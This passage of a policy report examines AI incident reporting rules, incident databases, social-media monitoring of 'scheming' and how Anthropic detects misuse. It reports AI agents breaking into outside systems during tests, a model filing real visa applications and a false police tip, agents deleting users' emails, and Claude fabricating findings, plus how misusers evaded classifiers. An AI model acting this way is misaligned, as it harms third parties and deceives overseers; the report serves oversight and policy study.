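All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they cannot shorten the time it takes to discover it. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. A security company's co-founder, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, counts 84 days from the breach to OpenAI's notification. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI therefore took about 54 days to discover the breach. A 72-hour rule would have cut the total to about 57 days, and a 15-day rule to about 69.

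In the other case, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic took 72 days to notice and told the police in early October. Reporting the tip as soon as Anthropic noticed it would have cut only a few days from a delay of more than ten weeks.

A duty to monitor would address the longer part of the delay, and in August OpenAI asked California to add one. Under its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would have to watch models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording covers the Hugging Face break-in but would leave out the wiki, because anyone could edit the pages the agents wrote on.

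OpenAI has also conceded that it should have given Australia preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first. A law can encourage early reports by accepting incomplete ones, as California's does.

### Federal requests without a federal law

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models, as CNA explained in September 2026. The White House began to press for reports that autumn. In late September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits. On 4 October President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI).

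Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 visa applications with the State Department. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and repeatedly submitted that instead between May and August. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. The task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm.

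No statute backed that demand. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the defence department's technology chief, to design a way for developers to send the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that, according to the White House, the members discussed no new laws or rules. Two days later Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the task force, cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) says the task force has 120 days to make recommendations, which puts the deadline at about the beginning of February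 2027.

On 16 October three agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. They were NIST, the national standards institute; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, which helps to protect civilian networks and infrastructure from cyberattack. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their two new definitions:

- In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures which the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight.
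- A control near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident, although the risk of one was imminent or could reasonably have been foreseen.

Neither definition mentions injury, money or an outside victim. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident, the AI system causes the problem. The Hugging Face break-in was both kinds of incident. The agents' probing of OpenAI's own research network, which set off the alert of 27 June, very probably was too. If OpenAI had followed these practices in June and recognised what was happening, it would have had an incident to share with NIST and the NSA two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

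"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies therefore exclude cases in which somebody hijacks an agent by planting instructions in the text it reads. This exclusion separates two problems that need different fixes, but a victim who sees only the attack can't tell whether anyone directed it, and needs a warning either way.

The agencies also advise developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent used those systems only to reach others. Under that advice, OpenAI would have notified RubyGems as soon as it found the activity in its logs. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the agencies also recommend telling the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

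In early December, incident reporting was still voluntary at the federal level. On 12 November, Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for reporting. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. Neither deadline applies to incident reporting.

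### What securities law makes companies disclose

Under an older federal duty, companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe in public documents their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They must also disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether such filings warn of harm from AI. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a human coder's. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers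 had filings from both before and after the event, so they could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

In 950 cases, or half, the company did not disclose the type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. It disclosed the type of risk both times in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99, and only beforehand in seven. Companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents themselves.

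Filings disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to elections. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had incidents of both kinds. In November 2024 its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings before and after that event warned of this type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, and neither filing mentioned a risk of that type. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a failing product costs the company money, whereas a weakened press in Turkey may not.

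The 50 per cent figure depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24, companies missed 42 per cent. If any mention of harm from AI counted, they still missed 26 per cent. Nearly half of the valid matches are also weak warnings, because they rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The incidents come from public databases built mostly from news stories, so the study can't measure how well companies disclose harms that never became news.

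Boilerplate may make the filings even less informative. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025. Earlier research on cybersecurity found that companies' risk disclosures were associated with later breaches, but the association weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to mention the risk whether or not they were especially exposed. The likelihood ratio of a disclosure had therefore moved closer to 1.

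### GovAI's seven recommendations

The GovAI brief asks US states and the EU to change their reporting rules in seven ways:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
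6. Pilot safe harbours, which give legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

Events in 2026 support most of this list. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, and the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. California's law covers internal use, but only above its high threshold. OpenAI chose which dates METR and Redwood would examine and left out the warnings from May and June. An independent investigator could have insisted on seeing them. With better attribution, outsiders would not have spent months working on account names containing "oai".

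The case for sharing lessons is particularly good. Anthropic found its own models' intrusions only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its records. A confidential report to officials in California or the EU would not have prompted that search unless they had passed the warning on.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) goes further and calls for independent incident reporting, which would not depend on the largest companies. One reason is that AI models anyone can download and run could power a worm, a program that spreads itself, and let it adapt as it moves from device to device, as University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June. Another is that SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with models below the frontier, and whoever runs a downloaded copy may have no contact with its developer.

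### How much to require

Companies' main worry about wider duties is that candid reports will be used against them in court. Hoefer warns that a good report lays out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Less than two weeks after he wrote, for example, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI had lost control of agents during testing, a figure the company had given to Bonta's office. OpenAI responded, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major developer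 has found.

Safe harbours are the usual answer. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Much depends on the breadth of the protection. If the law only stops a court from using the report as evidence, the state can still prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. If it protects the conduct described, a careless developer could escape responsibility by filing quickly. Even a well-drafted safe harbour might not have helped OpenAI here, because Bonta's office had served a subpoena in October and the company may have supplied the figure in reply. (A later section examines what aviation and medicine have learned about encouraging people to report.)

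Reports can also be misused. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help somebody build one that does the same, and an office that collects such accounts from every developer is an attractive target for spies. SB 53 addresses this partly by requiring only a short statement, and by requiring officials to weigh security and trade secrets before passing a report on. These limits protect the information but leave others less to learn from. A scheme could instead send technical details to a few cleared specialists and send possible victims only the traces to look for.

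Some companies object to the burden of reporting. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reports that Google, in its March 2025 advice to the White House, urged the government to avoid "overbroad disclosure requirements" like those under consideration in the EU. A developer that operates in all of the following jurisdictions will soon face deadlines of 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and two to 15 days in the EU, and will have to report to a different recipient in each. SB 53 could partly ease this burden because it lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, if one ever exists. Filing a few dozen reports a year costs little for OpenAI or Google but could be a serious expense for a small company, which is a reason to set duties by size or by risk.

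The remaining objection is that wide duties would give officials too many trivial reports to read. Companies would have good reason to over-report. Suppose a report costs $2,000 in staff time, and failing to file a required one brings a fine of $1 million, the maximum per violation in California. By the earlier formula for acting on a flag, the company should file whenever the chance that the law requires a report exceeds about 0.2 per cent. Among reports at that threshold, officials would read about 500 for each one the law required. Real fines are less certain, which raises the threshold, but the company still doesn't count officials' time among its costs.

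The number of reports would depend on how the law defines a reportable incident. The security executive writing in TechRadar counted roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, and thought the true number was probably over 80. A small office could read that many closely. But Anthropic's first scan of its old transcripts flagged 9.2 million, and nobody would want all of those reported. The federal definition relies mostly on the word "significant" to limit what gets reported, and two companies may interpret it differently. Their totals would then not be comparable, and a company that started to interpret the word more narrowly could hide a real rise in incidents.

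A law could also require reports of incidents while leaving near misses to a voluntary channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. The EU code of practice already makes a similar division. Signatories report only serious incidents, but internally they must take near misses into account when they identify risks and decide whether to reassess their safety frameworks. This spares officials from handling trivial cases, but outsiders learn of a near miss only if the developer recognises it and chooses to disclose it.

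## Public incident databases and the monitoring of social media

California and the EU keep AI incident reports confidential, so anyone outside government who wants to know whether a type of AI harm is growing has to count publicly known incidents. The two best-known databases of these incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, draw mainly on news stories.

### How a news story becomes a record

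Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, inspired by the accident archives of aviation and nuclear power. The database depends on submissions. According to Mengesha and colleagues, by mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors come across an article about an incident and submit it, though some run keyword alerts or search the foreign press with Google Translate. Human editors decide what qualifies and group reports of the same event under a single entry.

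The OECD's monitor is largely automated and much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards on the same date. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. The software processes the news in a moving four-day window, so if a lawsuit or a long analysis appears months after the event, the monitor may record it as a new incident. It also lets through articles about general trends rather than particular events.

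The choice of database can greatly change a count. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from another public collection called AIAAIC, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The researchers removed duplicates, so these figures do not measure what each source holds, but a count from only one source could have been very different.

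McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but few have. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains why. Companies fear that their records will be used against them in court. Governments find it politically easier to collect data on security flaws than data that exposes powerful companies to lawsuits, so McGregor advises them to start with AI security incidents.

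The number of AI incidents in a count based on news is the product of how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how often journalists report that harm. If use triples, the rate of harm halves and journalists become twice as likely to report each case, the count triples even though each use has become safer. Separating the three factors requires other data, which do not exist for most kinds of AI.

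### Self-driving cars as a test

Self-driving cars are an exception. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared those collision reports with the AI Incident Database's records of self-driving incidents. They say the comparison covers 85 months, but their stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74, so either the length or the dates are wrong.

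The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, which means that one accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in the other. Late news coverage was not the main reason for the weak correlation. Assuming a two-month lag in the news gave the best match, but raised the correlation only to 0.199, and no lag of up to six months gave a statistically significant result.

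Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases adapted from public health. The phases run from no evidence of harm, through rare, rapidly expanding and persistent ("endemic") harm, to harm that safeguards have made rare again. The rules look at how high the count is and whether it is rising. The two series fell into the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, is therefore

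κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Much of this result comes from the 46 of 85 months in which the database had no incidents. Those months fell in the "no evidence" phase, which the collision series was never in, so the two could not agree. In the other 39 months they agreed a third of the time, which is still poor. The empty months are also a failing, because collisions occurred in every one of them.

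A program that looks for dates when the average level shifts found five such changepoints in the collision reports and three in the database. Two were in both, in February 2021 and November 2024. The program found no changepoints in the database matching the other three in the collision reports, in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023.

The most worrying mismatch for an early-warning system involves Cruise, a robotaxi company. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged them about 20 feet, and Cruise suspended operations. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Yet the risk score calculated from the database rose over the same period, because the accident attracted so much coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but an official who relied on the news would have had no sign that the cars were no longer operating.

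The two sources count different things. The database includes incidents outside California and some involving cars with a human supervisor, while the state's records include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. The weak correlation means that a count of news-based incidents is a bad substitute for a count of collisions, but it doesn't mean that journalists miss the most serious crashes.

### What the corrections repaired

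Abraham and colleagues tried to correct the database's records for reporting delay, exposure and media attention. News reports of self-driving incidents appeared an average of 170 days after the event, so counts for the latest months are always too low. The researchers estimated how many reports were still to come and scaled up the counts for the last six months to match. This makes the recent counts more useful, but it cannot account for incidents that are never reported.

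Adjusting for miles driven was more informative. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile fell, which suggests that incidents continued because driving increased, not because the cars were getting worse. However, the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and the mileage covers only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere. Above all, the adjustment was possible only because state law requires companies to report their mileage.

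For self-driving cars, the researchers did not adjust for media attention because they believed that surges in coverage are brief and do not systematically distort the record. The Cruise case casts doubt on that belief. The researchers did adjust for attention in their second case, which had no official data.

### Deepfakes: a break that only hindsight could find

Deepfakes are AI-made imitations of real people's faces or voices. The AI Incident Database contained 296 incidents involving them between March 2017 and September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They built an index from the "stars" users had given each tool, halving the weight of each star every two years. They then used a statistical model to predict the number of incidents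 each month from this index, Google searches for "deepfake" and the trend over time, and looked for changepoints in the gap between the actual and predicted numbers.

The gap rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged only in 2023, roughly ten months after the adjusted series moved.

The March 2022 break could not have served as an early warning at the time, because the model used data up to September 2025, including the surge itself, to work out what was normal before the surge. The date also depends on the settings. When the researchers varied how quickly stars lost weight, the break fell in September 2021 or February 2022. When they allowed more changepoints, the main jump came in January 2023, no earlier than the surge in the raw count. They link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools,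 Roop and FaceFusion, but their appendix associates Roop with an explosion of deepfakes in 2023.

In all these versions, deepfake incidents moved to a higher level sometime between late 2021 and early 2023, but the results differ after that. In the version with more changepoints, incidents reached their highest level yet in 2025, at 13.2 a month, but the adjusted risk fell back to about its long-run average because the tools' popularity had grown even faster.

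Abraham and colleagues call the current phase "endemic unmitigated", but applying their six-phase rules to the same data gives "endemic mitigated". A regulator would take the first label to mean that safeguards are failing and the second to mean that they are working.

### The case for expert panels

Abraham and colleagues conclude that panels of people who know the technology, rather than a formula, should choose the label. The panels would read the incidents, use the statistics as one source of evidence and then declare a phase, much as public health authorities do in an epidemic. Abraham and colleagues point out that people already treat informal statements as such declarations. In early 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog stated that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud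 happening on an industrial scale.

To show what a panel might do, the researchers read the self-driving incidents themselves. They excluded Tesla's cars, which had human supervisors, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that risk depends mostly on miles driven. They looked for reports that showed a change in where and how widely the cars were operating, and picked out a collision between a Waymo car and a bus in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that revealed the company's expansion, and the Cruise accident of October 2023 that ended that expansion.

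This gives a sensible explanation of the rise and fall in collisions, which the formulas had not detected in the same records. But the researchers did not convene a panel, and they already had the collision data, so they knew roughly what to look for. The two Cruise events also came six months and two months after the nearest changepoints in the collision reports. The assumption about safety is also risky, because a panel that made it could overlook a faulty software update, the kind of problem an early-warning system should catch. A fairer trial would give experts only the news reports for another technology and then compare their verdict with official data they had not seen.

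### Comparing harm with exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a simpler method that compares two periods. The analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for each period. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources and then experts' estimates. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst declines to answer.

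If harm has grown faster than exposure, harm per use has risen. The method calls a problem "escalating" when both exposure and harm per use are rising, and "mitigating" when exposure is rising but harm per use is falling. When exposure is falling, the problem is "concentrating" if harm per use is rising and "receding" if it is not. Anything too uncertain is "unclassifiable".

Their worked example concerns how often a chatbot encourages thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage them, when Americans turn to it for support with such thoughts.

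| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Cases of harm counted in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000- to 55,000-fold |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | About 10-fold |
| Cases of harm in the monitor after cleaning | 1 | 4 | 4-fold |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
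| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

Two entries account for almost all of the increase in the second row. One covers a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The other covers an assessment of chatbot characters, on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote harm. The language model used for the count recorded these two entries as thousands of cases. A graph of the total would show a sharp rise in harm in 2025, largely because OpenAI chose to publish a statistic, and a company that published none would not have added to that rise.

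The OECD's monitor had the opposite problem, with many entries for few events. After removing duplicates and general articles from the 77 entries for 2025, the researchers were left with three separate incidents involving four cases of harm.

For the estimates in the last two rows, Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's figure that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied it to their estimate of weekly US users of all chatbots, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then used OpenAI's ratings of its own models' answers to estimate the share of bad answers, which they put at about 60 per cent until July 2025 and about 8 per cent by the last quarter of the year.

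More people received bad answers in 2025 than in 2024, but any one conversation was less likely to go wrong. Harm grew more slowly than exposure, so the verdict is "mitigating". After allowing for error in the estimates, the method gives that verdict a probability of 59 per cent, against 32 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 10 per cent for "escalating".

This is a more useful answer than either database could give, but it relies heavily on OpenAI. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad answers, so dividing harm by exposure returns that share. The result is therefore OpenAI's assessment of its own models, extended to every other company's. The trend would hold if OpenAI was equally lenient towards all its models, but if it judged newer models more generously, part of the apparent improvement would come from that leniency.

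The method works poorly for deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues also tried it on cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not classify either, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

### Posts on X, stage by stage

Newspapers seldom cover a coding agent that deletes somebody's files, but programmers often complain about it online within minutes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, has used such complaints to look for "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers did not intend. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, examined posts on X, formerly Twitter, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as acting against a user's wishes without hiding it. The work had four stages:

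1. **Collection.** A search found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. **Screening.** A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant and kept doubtful ones, leaving 183,420.
3. **Scoring.** Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images and rated the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of behaviour for which an ordinary error was the less plausible explanation. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
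4. **Merging.** Software combined posts that described the same event, first by similar wording and then by product, type of action and date. A further review corrected the larger groups. This left 698 incidents.

The merging matters because one story can account for many of the posts. An agent's deletion of a user's emails produced 112 of the 895 posts, or one in eight.

Most of the 698 incidents were minor, with 516 scoring exactly 5. Only one, the coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer, scored 8, and none scored 9. Because about three-quarters of the incidents were just above the cut-off, the total depends heavily on how the model distinguishes a 4 from a 5.

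A post can also be fake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider shared chat links safe from tampering, but anyone can edit a screenshot. They instructed the scoring model to reject jokes, memes, scams and advertisements, where fakes are more likely, and to assess whether the evidence was plausible. The model had to choose the lower score when undecided between two, and to treat a case as an ordinary error when it could not distinguish it from scheming. A post with no transcript was supposed to score 0, but at least one passed the screening.

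These checks rely on a language model's judgement of the post itself. The researchers investigated the background of some incidents, but they had no way to detect altered images, and they suggest also contacting the people who posted. They compare their data with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Officials can't be sure of every report, but a pattern across many reports can still be informative.

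To test the scoring, two experts independently rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The researchers then tried nine language models and chose Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest agreement with the experts' consensus, at 0.77. The model therefore scores posts about as well as the experts do. But a good forgery could fool both the experts and the model, so their agreement is not evidence that a screenshot is real.

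A test on 52 posts also cannot detect a low rate of false alarms, and even a low rate would matter here. If the model wrongly accepted one in 1,000 of the irrelevant posts that reached it, about 180 of the 895 credible reports would be mistakes.

### What else could explain the rise

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed screening rose 1.7-fold and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so general talk about AI misbehaving explains only part of the rise. The share of screened posts that the model classified as credible also roughly tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent.

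One obvious explanation is that people were using agents more. An agent with access to files and email can do things a chatbot cannot, and developers released several new agents in those months. OpenClaw, the agent framework behind the deleted emails, came out only in November 2025. If the number of tasks people gave agents rose fivefold, the rate of misbehaviour per task did not change. Shaffer Shane and colleagues have no figures for agent use and acknowledge that they cannot rule out this explanation.

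Posting habits may have changed too. The comparison with all screened posts adjusts for more talk about scheming, but not for users becoming more likely to post a clear screenshot when an agent disobeys. A widely shared story like that of the deleted emails could encourage this. If agent use doubled and users became two and a half times as likely to post good evidence, together these changes would produce the whole increase even if the models' behavior stayed the same.

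It is also hard to tell scheming from incompetence. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood its instructions, and the researchers accept that poor comprehension could explain many of the more harmful cases.

Later figures make the trend less clear. The centre now runs a permanent Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). But the earlier study had already counted 319 in the month to 12 March. If the observatory still counts in the same way, the monthly figure must have fallen during the spring and returned to about its earlier level in July. OpenAI also admitted in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That admission may have made users quicker to notice and post about strange behaviour.

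Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) adds that the share of more serious incidents has risen. An increase in posting would not obviously raise that share unless people had also begun to look harder for deception.

Developers could resolve much of this by publishing how many tasks their agents carry out each month. Without the developers' help, researchers could survey the same group of programmers every month about how many tasks they had given to agents, how often an agent had disobeyed, and whether they had posted about it.

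## Detecting misuse: account monitoring and published threat reports

People who use a chatbot for fraud or espionage have good reason to keep quiet about it, unlike programmers, who complain on X when an agent deletes their files. The company that runs the model is often the first able to notice misuse, because its computers process every request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026 and explains how it found many of them.

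### From a blocked request to a ban

In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden kinds, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that affected how easily it spreads and how well it evades immunity. They appeared to be civilians, but a military institute would host the work, so Anthropic's staff investigated further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the traffic, and told governments and the other AI developers affected, but the operator was back within days.

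A classifier works better when a single request reveals its purpose than when the harm becomes clear only from many requests together. Claude refused nine out of ten of an Iranian malware developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread the work over many small sessions. In another case, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 Claude-powered personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign that the customers were paying to meet people who didn't exist.

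Clustering links accounts that appear to share an operator, based on clues such as internet addresses, payment details or near-identical instructions. One person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, always in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Such a regular pattern is easy to match across accounts. The method works less well when several people share an account. More than a dozen unrelated customers used one reseller's account, and only one of them had used it to write a grant application about poxviruses. Stolen access keys cause a similar problem. A French-speaking hacker used stolen keys for a month, and the hacker's traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners.

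Human investigators can read weeks of conversations together and compare them with public records. Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers and disguised connections, then repeatedly named their employers while talking to Claude. But investigators can only read what the company has kept. Some customers use a zero-data-retention service, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can't later see what it was part of. The chikungunya platform used such a service, and its customers continued to reach Claude through one after the bans.

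Anthropic wants to require some data retention, and to check users' identities and institutions, before it gives anyone access to its most advanced biological capabilities. The retained data would help investigators, but honest customers have reasons for wanting their data deleted, and a store of sensitive conversations is a target for thieves. Limiting the requirement to the riskiest uses reduces both problems.

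Outsiders sometimes have information that an AI company can't see. A tip from INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project, which investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account in the Central African Republic. Its user was writing pro-Russian material for a local radio station. Anthropic could see the scripts and the instructions behind them, while the investigators knew about the station and its backers.

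A ban closes an account immediately but does not stop the person using it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The user also learns from the ban that they have been noticed, and the company can no longer see what they do next. The company may also refer the case to the police, but for many kinds of misuse it has to decide for itself whether a conversation is alarming enough to report. OpenAI allegedly faced that decision before the school shooting described in the first section and did not alert the authorities.

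### The GTG-1002 campaign and its missing evidence

Publication is the last step, and it lets other companies and possible victims look for the same activity. One of the best-known cases is the espionage campaign by GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group mentioned earlier. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its operators posed as security testers and gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic eventually detected them because the activity was sustained. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations where it thought this appropriate.

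In the September 2026 report, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that it says used Claude to write and rewrite the sites' articles.

| | GTG-1002 | Fake news network |
|---|---|---|
| First activity | Not published | Operators registered the websites in mid-2025 |
| Detection | Mid-September 2025 | Signs of coordination dated 11 September 2025 |
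| Publication | 13 November 2025 | 10 September 2026 |
| Evidence for outsiders | Types of target and an account of the method | Sample website names, linked X accounts, a shared technical identifier |

Because Anthropic did not publish the date of GTG-1002's first activity, outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. Anthropic also named no victims and gave no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that other organisations could search for in their own logs. Its estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work rests on request volumes and timing that only Anthropic has seen. The report did include unflattering details. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

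Anthropic's next threat report met the same objection. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company was again making claims that "cannot be verified" and that the media were repeating them uncritically. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the subject. It was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn (WDBO, 2026), and a long section of the report accused Chinese competitors of copying Claude.

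The complaint is only partly fair for the fake news network. Anyone can check the listed websites' registration dates and compare their articles, which is enough to establish that a coordinated network existed. The claim that its operators used Claude and the timing of the response still depend on Anthropic's records. If Anthropic noticed the coordination on 11 September 2025, it took at least eleven weeks to act, because the report covers only operations it disrupted from December onwards.

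One of the espionage cases has some outside support. In July 2026 Microsoft described the same method of stealing data from hotel guests that Anthropic later attributed to Russian spies. This is good corroboration if Microsoft found the evidence independently, but security companies often exchange information.

The complaint is strongest for the biology cases. Anthropic withheld the countries, the institutions and most of the techniques, so outsiders have almost nothing to check. It explained in the report that it did so because the people involved are working scientists, it does not claim that they meant harm, and naming them could put them in danger. These are good reasons not to publish names, but they don't prevent Anthropic from showing the transcripts to an independent reviewer under a confidentiality agreement and letting the reviewer publish a verdict.

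### What a count of banned accounts measures

Companies also publish totals of banned accounts. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. Like the incident counts discussed earlier, that number rises when detection improves as well as when misuse increases. It also depends on how many accounts each person opens. According to Anthropic, a single company, Moonshot, used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts in 2026, while a dozen people could use one reseller's account.

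The violations that can lead to a ban also vary in seriousness, from using Claude in an unsupported country to attacking a hospital. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

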